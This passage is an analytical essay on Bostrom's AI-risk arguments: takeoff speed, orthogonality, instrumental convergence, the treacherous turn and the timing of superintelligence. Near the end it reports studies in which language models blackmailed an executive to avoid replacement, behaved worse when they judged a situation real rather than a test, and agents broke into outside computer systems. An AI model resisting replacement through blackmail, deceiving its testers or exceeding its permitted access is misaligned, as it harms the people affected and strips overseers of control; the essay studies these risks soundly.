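AI researchers don't need to build a factory to test an algorithm, so their work may be less exposed to Kelly's objection. But they need computers to run experiments, and if the supply of computers stayed fixed, a million AI researchers might just wait in line for the same machines.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour. Nordhaus applied the same measure to capital and labour. If the elasticity is high, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, for instance by planning fewer and better experiments.

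Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI research. In their baseline model, computing and labour were good substitutes, so AI systems could speed up research without many more computers. But in their other model, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as AI systems get larger, the elasticity was about zero, so more AI researchers would achieve little without more computing.

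They acknowledge that their data were limited, especially on research computing and wages. The contrast still shows that the answer depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at full scale. If small experiments are enough, a software-only explosion is possible. Otherwise, progress is limited by how fast people or machines can build chips and data centres. It could still be quick, but it would probably take longer than a few days.

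In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) distinguish two feedback loops. In one, the current state of AI algorithms directly affects how fast they improve. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then help to improve the algorithms. The second loop could be weakened by a shortage of computing power for experiments, for training new models, or for running the AI systems that do the research. It could also be weakened by a shortage of human labour, if AI systems can do only some parts of the research.

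*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a model of this last shortage. Research consists of many tasks, of which AI systems can do a share α and people have to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing, research capacity can't exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the capacity of the human researchers working alone, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the model takes to be less than 1. The ceiling exists because the remaining human tasks hold up everything else. It rises with automation because people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

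| Share of tasks AI systems can do | Highest possible speedup if σ is close to 0 | Highest possible speedup if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no ceiling from labour | no ceiling from labour |

When σ is close to zero, automating 90% of the tasks allows at most a tenfold speedup. Automating 90% of the remaining tasks raises that limit to a hundredfold. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest to automate.

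This makes it difficult to learn much from the early stages. A laboratory could hand over half its research to AI systems and see its work speed up by less than a factor of two. That wouldn't be strong evidence against an explosion, because under the model we should expect a small effect at that stage whether or not an explosion comes later. A high share of automated work isn't strong evidence for an explosion either, because people may still be doing the tasks that limit the pace. It would be more informative to measure how fast the algorithms improve, and whether that rate keeps rising as AI systems take over more tasks.

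### Gradual progress so far

Bostrom seems to accept that progress has been more gradual than it might have been. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he said that AI systems already come close to human level, use natural language and understand our concepts. He contrasted this with a sudden discovery that leads to superintelligence in a very short time, which would have left people much less time to prepare and, he thinks, made it much harder to get them to take alignment seriously.

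This is good news about the period before takeoff, but it doesn't contradict his 2014 forecast. He defines takeoff as starting only when a machine reaches human level. AI systems could improve steadily until then, and much faster once they can do all of the research. But gradual progress makes the fastest scenarios less likely, because it has used up some of the unexploited resources that were expected to produce a jump. A takeoff lasting months or years now looks much easier to defend than one lasting hours.

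Even that would be hard to manage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people would have to deal with its consequences far faster than their institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. A superintelligence that did what people intended could solve some of the problems, but others would arise before it existed.

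## Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could end humanity

Bostrom argues that people can't count on a superintelligence to treat them well. If they could, the speed of the takeoff would matter much less. He argues that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without hating anyone, just by pursuing some other goal very effectively. He makes a good case that this could happen. How likely it is depends mostly on whether developers can give a system the goal they intend, and whether they would notice in time if they failed.

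### The premises

Bostrom develops the argument over several papers and chapters without numbering its steps. It has roughly five premises:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. For most final goals, an agent does better if it survives, acquires resources and keeps its goal unchanged.
3. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let it take over the world.
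4. It is hard to specify a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue.
5. A system with an unsafe goal may behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong.

He adds that human bodies contain useful atoms and that people need many other resources to stay alive. If all this is true, the first superintelligence could have the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone, and its developers might not find out until it was too late.

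| Premise | What follows if it is true | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are independent of intelligence | Developers can't rely on a very intelligent machine to be kind | A sufficiently intelligent machine would become moral by itself |
| Most goals make survival and resources useful | A harmless-sounding goal can bring a machine into conflict with people | Only machines with hostile goals are dangerous |
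| The first superintelligence may gain a decisive lead | A single failure could be final | People or other AI systems could contain a failure |
| A safe goal is hard to specify | A careful, well-meaning team could build a dangerous machine | Only careless or malicious teams would |
| An unsafe system may behave well while weak | Passing safety tests is poor evidence of safety | Developers would find the fault and correct it |

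Bostrom's conclusion depends most on the last two premises. If developers could reliably specify safe goals, the first two premises would be reassuring, because a machine of any intelligence could have a safe goal and would have a reason to keep it. If unsafe systems could be detected early, developers could fix them while they were still weak. The decisive lead matters less, since AI systems could cause a catastrophe without any one of them dominating the world.

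If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. But they aren't independent, because a system capable of gaining a decisive lead would probably also be good at hiding its intentions.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible mind. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes a final goal as one that everything else an agent does is meant to serve.

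Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. This kind of skill doesn't determine a goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scoring, the same search that found the best moves will find the worst ones.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which minds are possible, not which people are likely to build. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version in three steps. Superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist; if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals; and the same is true of any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly.

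Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood a moral truth would be motivated to act on it. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that this view would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. Bostrom replies that a machine could be an excellent planner and still lack whatever is needed to fully understand moral truths. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be very good at getting what he wants.

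This reply makes the thesis easier to defend but less interesting, because it defines intelligence to exclude any understanding that might change an agent's goals. The thesis is still enough for Bostrom's argument, because a machine that plans brilliantly but doesn't grasp why ethics matters would be just as dangerous, whether or not philosophers considered it fully rational.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

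Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists five such aims and gives exceptions to each.

| Intermediate aim | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy or successor would pursue the same goal |
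| Keeping the same final goal | An agent whose goal changes will stop pursuing the old one | Adopting a new goal would make others trust it |
| Greater intelligence | Better decisions make success more likely | Good advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Developing it costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | The agent can't use them, or rivals already hold them |

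Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of when intelligence stops being useful. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom expects the thesis to apply most strongly to a superintelligence without serious rivals. Such a machine would need to build only one spacecraft that copies itself to gradually collect resources from much of the observable universe. Even if it cared only about what happened on Earth, it could use these resources to build computers that improve its planning or to strengthen defences around the planet. He admits that when several powerful agents compete, their reasons for acting are more complicated and nobody understands them well.

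### The paperclip example

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He suggests that well-meaning programmers might create something like this by making a big mistake in designing its goals.

The machine would judge every plan by how many paperclips it expected the plan to produce. At first it might run a factory efficiently, as its owners wanted. But if they switched it off or changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so it would have a reason to resist both. It wouldn't change its own goal either, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had. More metal, energy and land would mean more paperclips, and it would have no reason to leave any of these resources for people. Eventually it would turn the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into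 paperclip factories.

Bostrom uses the paperclip maximizer to show that a machine could be extremely intelligent, have a goal that sounds harmless and destroy humanity as a side effect. He isn't predicting that anyone will build one. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the goal is a useful illustration because it is unlikely and doesn't provoke strong feelings, as curing cancer or winning wars would.

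Bostrom argues that asking for a limited number of paperclips would not fix the problem, because a machine told to make 32 could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It could count them again, check that each met the specification, and then acquire more resources to verify those checks. Each repetition would add less certainty, but the machine would continue as long as no other action served its goal better.

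This answer assumes that the machine has no reason to limit its use of resources. If the goal included even a small penalty for using them, the machine would stop once another check was worth less than the penalty. The programmers would then have to define the penalty so that it covered every kind of damage they cared about, which is another version of the original problem. Still, it seems easier to define "don't use much" than to define everything people value, so limited goals may be safer than Bostrom suggests.

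### Gaining a decisive lead

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, because it could plan better than anyone else and develop new technologies first. In the 2014 book, he considers whether it would use such an advantage. He notes that the United States was for a time the only country with nuclear weapons and didn't use them to take over the world.

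Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the reasons for human restraint wouldn't apply to an artificial system. For example, few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing everything would hurt more than doubling their wealth would help. A machine that valued every paperclip equally would accept such a bet at any odds better than even.

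This premise depends on a fairly fast and concentrated takeoff. It also assumes that intelligence can quickly produce the technology needed to take over. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that slow physical experiments would get in the way. In his model, an agent picks the most productive hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

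β + (1 − β)r.

An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore make discoveries at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, and it reaches that limit only when almost all the hypotheses are useless. If a tenth of them are productive, it is less than five times as fast. Each test takes equally long for both agents. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when experiments were slow and physical, compared with 9.4 when they were fast and digital.

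The model's point about laboratory work is good, but its assumptions build in much of its conclusion. Its agents can't invent quicker tests, run several at once or learn more from each result, which are some of the main ways better scientists outperform worse ones. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work has much weaker bottlenecks. A superintelligence might gain a great deal of power by breaking into computer systems, making money or persuading people, without inventing new physical technology.

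### Specifying a safe goal

In the 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer would have to define it. Defining it as enjoyment of human potential wouldn't help, because the programmer would have to define those words too. The definition would eventually have to reduce to mathematical operations and the contents of particular memory locations.

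An incomplete definition of a machine's goal could have terrible results. In an essay on Bostrom's book published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Danaher describes the book's example of a machine told to make people smile. The machine might paralyse their faces in a permanent grin. If its programmers ruled out direct interference with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", meaning the machine achieves the goal as written in a way its programmers would hate.

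Yudkowsky makes a related point by comparing human values to a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to the one they wanted. He thinks a goal that captured almost all human values could likewise produce a future that people would find worthless. The analogy seems too strong as a general rule, since parents and children, or citizens of different countries, disagree about a lot without finding each other's lives worthless. But none of them can remake the world exactly as they would like, and small differences matter more when one agent can.

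Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might understand what its programmers meant and still not do it. Its goal would be to make people happy according to the definition in its code, so it would care about the programmers' intentions only if knowing them was useful. It might use that knowledge to pretend that it shared their aims.

### Behaving well until it is strong

Bostrom calls this last possibility the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book, introduces it with a story. Self-driving vehicles and military robots cause accidents at first, but fewer as they become more intelligent, and the public reasonably concludes that smarter AI is safer. A team then develops a general AI and tests it in isolation. The AI becomes more cooperative as it improves, so the team releases it, and it destroys them. Bostrom sums up the danger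 as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

A machine with an unsafe goal might behave well because it expected its developers to shut it down or change it otherwise. If it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal, it might not mind being shut down. Bostrom suggests that it could deliberately fail in a reassuring way, so that the developers would draw the wrong lesson and trust the next system more.

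The turn can happen without deception. A machine whose goal was to make its sponsor happy might at first do this by answering questions well and earning money. Later it might become intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests couldn't have revealed this plan, because the machine hadn't yet thought of it.

If an unsafe system can deceive its developers, passing safety tests may not show that it is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has an unsafe goal. If such a system would pass every test, then passing leaves the chance at 10%. But if it would have a 50% chance of giving itself away in each test, ten passes in a row would reduce the chance that the system is unsafe to about one in 9,000, provided the tests were independent. So Bostrom's argument requires unsafe systems to deceive people very consistently.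 A superintelligence might do so, but less capable systems would come first, and some of them would probably try to deceive people and fail, which would warn developers. Developers could still draw the wrong conclusion, for instance by training systems until they stopped getting caught.

### Two kinds of safeguard

Bostrom divides safeguards into those that limit what a system can do, such as keeping it off the internet, and those that shape what it is trying to do. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Bostrom and Muehlhauser, the head of a research institute on AI risk, regard such confinement as a useful extra precaution during development. But they don't think people should rely on it, because it pits human intelligence against a superhuman one. Even if one team confined its system, other teams would probably be close behind, and some might be less careful.

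Shaping motivation would be a more lasting solution if it worked. In 2003 Bostrom wanted friendliness to be the machine's top goal, and argued that a machine that really had this goal would want to keep it. But the machine might then also keep its designers' mistakes. Muehlhauser and Bostrom ask what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built such a machine with their own values, which allowed slavery. One proposed solution is to have the machine work out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. The designers would then have to specify "wiser", but they wouldn't have to settle every moral question in advance.

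### Whether a machine can have motives

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books in 2014 and argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, though people design them to behave as if they do. In his view, someone could program a robot to kill people, but a computer couldn't decide to, because it can't make decisions.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer this kind of objection by saying that a machine doesn't need to be conscious to steer the future more effectively than people can. Searle's own favourite example, the computer that beat the world chess champion, supports them, because it didn't have to want to win in order to win. Bostrom also avoids claiming that machines would feel urges. He notes that people don't have a "drive" to file their tax returns, but most of them do it because not filing would interfere with their other plans.

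Searle's objection does have some value as a warning about words like "goal". People usually have fairly stable desires that explain what they do in many situations. A program may act as though it has a goal in one situation and not in another. Bostrom's argument requires a system that consistently pursues one goal over long periods, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he writes that humans have both because they evolved in competition with one another, and that being intelligent isn't the same as wanting something. This is a good answer to films about robot rebellions, but Bostrom agrees with it, since his first premise is that intelligence and goals are separate. He expects a machine to seek power because power is useful for most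 goals, even if the machine has no interest in dominating anyone.

Pinker also thinks it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world and still misunderstand a simple request. But Bostrom's machine understands the request, and the problem is that its developers failed to give it the goal of doing what they meant. Pinker's better objection is that engineers test their products and wouldn't hand control of the world to a machine they had barely tried. This is a reason to doubt scenarios in which developers are careless, but a weaker one if competition rushes them or if tests don't reveal the faults.

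### Two meanings of intelligence

Vincent Müller, who ran the expert survey with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon raised a more serious objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that Bostrom's case uses "intelligence" in two senses. To become powerful enough to threaten everyone, a machine would need general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and reject them. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of achieving a fixed goal. They doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could take over the world, while one with general intelligence might reconsider a goal such as making paperclips.

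In 2003 Bostrom included "general wisdom" and social skills in superintelligence and expected such a machine to be better than people at moral thinking, but in 2012 he defined intelligence as roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Someone could accept both definitions and still doubt that they describe the same machine.

The most plausible reply is that instrumental reasoning could be enough, because a machine much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would be dangerous even if it never questioned its final goal. It could also reflect on goals without changing its own, just as a person can understand another religion well enough to predict what its followers will do without converting. The machine would need some standard to judge whether paperclips are worth making, and Müller and Cannon would need to show why that standard would be ours.

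Nothing guarantees that a superintelligent machine would keep its goals after reflecting on them. People change their values by thinking about them, partly because those values are vague and conflict with one another. A machine that learned its values from people might do the same. Reflection could therefore make its values better or worse, and Bostrom's assumption of one fixed, clearly defined goal may not fit such a machine.

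### How much convergence follows from rationality

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the instrumental convergence thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their existing desires, and give them more choices later. He didn't find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, and concluded that rationality gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

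A simple case shows how the preference for more choices arises. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later among three different outcomes. If the agent ranks all four outcomes at random, its favourite will be among the three 75% of the time, so it will usually take the second action. This tendency depends on how the options are arranged. If shutting down led to three of the four outcomes and staying on led to one, the same agent would usually prefer to shut down.

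Defenders of Bostrom can reply that nobody will choose an AI's desires at random. Developers want systems that complete long projects, and a system usually can't complete a project if someone switches it off or takes away its resources. That reply seems right, but it changes the argument, because the danger then comes more from the goals that companies have reason to build into AI systems than from rationality itself. Developers would also have more control over the danger, since they could choose goals with short time limits or train systems to accept being shut down.

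### Counting possible goals

People sometimes argue that an AI would probably have an unsafe goal because unsafe goals vastly outnumber safe ones. Danaher uses a version of this argument to explain why Yudkowsky thinks values are fragile. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, criticized this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), focusing mainly on the argument that trained systems would probably scheme against their developers.

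They point out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks shouldn't be able to learn. For any set of training examples, far more of the solutions that fit them get new examples wrong than right. Yet networks usually do well on new examples, because training doesn't pick solutions at random.

This is convincing against anyone who treats an AI's goal as a random draw. Bostrom mostly doesn't need that assumption, since he claims only that unsafe goals are possible and that simple ones are probably easier to build in. But without counting possible goals, his argument gives no estimate of how likely an unsafe one is. Estimating that requires studying what training produces. Good performance on new examples isn't enough to show that a system's goals are safe, because a system that cared about its developers' aims and one that only pretended to could give the same answers until circumstances changed.

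### How the argument fits the AI that was built

Bostrom's programmer had to define happiness in code, but the developers of language models didn't, because the models learned how people use the word from enormous amounts of text. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 is already good at working out what people want. He takes this as evidence that specifying human values is easier than researchers such as Yudkowsky had expected.

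Others reply, correctly, that Bostrom never said a superintelligence would fail to understand people, only that it might not care. But in his examples, the programmers fix the goal while the machine is still too limited to understand it. By the time it knows what they meant, it has a reason to resist correction. If a system instead understands happiness while it is still weak, its developers can use that understanding in training. This makes the fourth premise less convincing than it was in 2014, although developers still have to ensure that the system acts on what it understands.

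In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4 might only be pretending to have ethical motives. He thinks this is possible but less plausible than the simpler explanation that training worked. He also accepts that success with GPT-4 doesn't prove that smarter systems will be easy to align. Bostrom said in his 2026 interview with Watson that developments so far were in some ways better than people might have feared, partly because AI systems understand our concepts. But he said alignment was far from solved and the risk was still considerable.

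Researchers have also begun testing for the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 language models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, a model told to promote American industry read messages showing that an executive planned to replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

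The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often models would behave like this in ordinary use. The models may also have been following a familiar kind of plot. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with about 7% when it wrote that it was being tested. This difference is worrying because tests may understate how often a model would misbehave when it believes the situation is real.

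Some models also tried blackmail when the messages said that the replacement would share their goal. This doesn't fit Bostrom's theory very well, because an agent that valued survival only as a means to its goal would have much less reason to object. The models may have picked up something closer to a human dislike of being replaced, which would also be dangerous, but for a different reason.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, including breaking into other organizations' computer systems during tests. This happened while the agents could still be stopped, so their developers got the kind of early warning that Bostrom's story leaves out. That counts somewhat against the idea that bad behaviour will stay hidden. But the developers hadn't wanted this behaviour and had already trained the agents to follow human instructions, so the incidents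 also lend some support to the idea that good behaviour is hard to guarantee.

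## Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom has given two very different answers to how long people should wait before building superintelligence. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In 2026 he counted only people alive now, and concluded that they should often wait a few years at most. Each answer follows fairly directly from its premises, so his answer depends heavily on which people he counts.

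### Counting everyone who might ever live

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered what is lost when technology arrives late. If people could eventually settle other star systems, the energy and materials there could support an enormous number of good lives, and a delay means that some of those lives never happen. Avoiding extinction matters more than avoiding delay, because extinction would prevent all of those lives and delay only a small share. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom says the earlier paper showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

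Suppose civilization would last a billion years if it survived the arrival of superintelligence. Delaying that arrival by a year would then lose a billionth of the future. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth at least a hundredth of it, which would justify a delay of at least ten million years. Someone who expects civilization to last only 10,000 years would still accept a delay of a century for the same improvement.

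Bostrom's practical rule is to choose whatever gives the best chance of an acceptable outcome, and to consider speed only when the options are about equally safe. The rule doesn't justify waiting forever, because a civilization that never developed advanced technology might also lose most of its potential.

The argument depends on treating people who might exist as if they had a claim to exist. Many people reject this, because someone who is never born isn't there to miss anything. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills the people alive at the time, and the billion years without people afterwards add nothing to the loss. The case for delaying by millions of years then disappears, since nobody alive today would benefit.

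### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will soon die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could develop treatments for ageing and save most people who are still alive.

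His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, and that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding the result. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08% a year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at about 0.07%, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom calls this conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

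The general formula uses m₀ and m₁ for the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ for how good life is before and after. Launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest risk if life is no better | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
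| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality of life, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

It also depends on using an average. At a risk of 96%, launching gives people 56 years on average instead of 40, but each of them has a 96% chance of dying immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, and he adds a version of the model in which each extra year is worth less than the one before.

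Discounting the future makes a bigger difference to this first result, which is one of the least stable in the paper. If people care 3% less about each year than about the previous one, most of the 1,400 years are too far off to matter much, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

### When to stop waiting

In practice, people could use a delay to make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the probability of catastrophe, P, falls by a constant proportion each year, at a rate r. The best time to launch can be found by asking what people gain and lose by waiting one more year:

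- They gain a year of ordinary life.
- The risk falls by rP. A successful launch gives people 1/m₁ years, so this is worth rP/m₁ years.
- A fraction m₀ of them die before the launch and miss their chance of a long life, which costs m₀(1 − P)/m₁ years.

Waiting makes sense as long as the first two add up to more than the third. They are equal when

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀),

and that is the time to launch. Bostrom gets the same answer in his first appendix by maximizing total life expectancy.

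In Bostrom's model, m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. If r is 0.1, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19%, which takes about nine and a half years from a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom lists 9.4 years in his table because he has the risk fall by exactly 10% each year, which makes r about 0.105 and the threshold 18.6%.

About 21% of people would die during those 9.4 years, and the rest would face a 19% risk at launch. A person's overall chance of getting the long life would still rise, from 50% to 64%.

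| Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
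| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader who reimplemented the model pointed out the error in the paper's online discussion, and the formula confirms it.

Very fast progress in AI safety favours an early launch because AI soon becomes safe enough, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a year's delay lowers it by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of the population dies. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest waits, but from a starting risk of 50%, no rate justifies waiting more than about ten years.

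The death rate in this model seems too high for the near future. If 170,000 people die every day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom assumes. His figure gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die decades from now. If the death rate stayed at 0.75%, people should wait until the risk fell to 6%, which would take about twenty years from a starting risk of 50%. But the rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhere between nine and twenty years. Bostrom sensibly advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, but this simplification consistently makes waiting look more harmful than it is.

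Discounting usually lengthens the wait. It adds the discount rate, ρ, to the bottom of the formula:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀ + ρ).

People wait for a lower risk if they discount future years, because they give up less by postponing the distant years of a very long life. At a discount rate of 3%, the 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

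The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people don't want to put off the improvement. When Bostrom assumes life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 6.7.

The same method can be applied to the goal of *Astronomical Waste*, which is to avoid extinction. Individual deaths no longer count against waiting, since new people keep being born, and the only cost that matters is the chance that something else destroys civilization first. If that chance is h a year, the time to launch is when

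P = h/(r + h).

With h at 0.1% a year and AI risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is just under 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes about 38 years. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the difference between 9 and 38 years comes entirely from which people are counted.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects the rate of safety progress to change over time. He distinguishes the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He thinks safety research would progress fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with the work. He expects progress to slow after that because the remaining problems would be harder.

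In his illustrative scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The first 1.3 years therefore cut the risk almost in half, while the next five years, at 5% a year, remove less than a quarter of what is left. This is why the best pause is so often exactly 1.3 years.

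Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it. He also considers what would happen if people could choose how fast to reach AGI. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. The best plan is then to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years at the end. If the risk starts at 80%, it's better to use the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

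So the case for hurrying requires a starting risk that isn't extremely high, and a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect the burst, but he chose its size himself. If research on weaker systems were almost as useful, there would be much less reason to rush.

In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is and use tests to find out. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five on average. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

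This assumption fits badly with Bostrom's earlier argument about the treacherous turn, because an AI hiding an unsafe goal might pass every test. Bostrom says his hypothetical tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one, but he relies on them to catch the most dangerous systems, which may also be the best at hiding their goals.

### What he thinks of pauses

Although his models often favour a pause, Bostrom worries that real pauses would go wrong. He lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later when it would help. It might push research into secret military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Kurzweil had some of the same worries when he declined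 to sign the pause letter of 2023.

Bostrom most favours a pause by the leading developer. That developer could use some of its lead to take extra precautions, without any new laws or inspectors, and the pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the military or outlive its purpose. A worldwide ban could close the military loophole if inspectors could verify it, but there would be a greater risk that it would never end or that enforcing it would lead to a totalitarian world government. Bostrom also sees some promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

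Bostrom's preferred pause seems too short for his purposes. He says the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors. That lead might cover the first 0.3 years, when safety improves fastest, but not the 1.3 years that many of his scenarios call for. A longer pause would require several developers or governments to cooperate, which would again raise many of the problems he lists.

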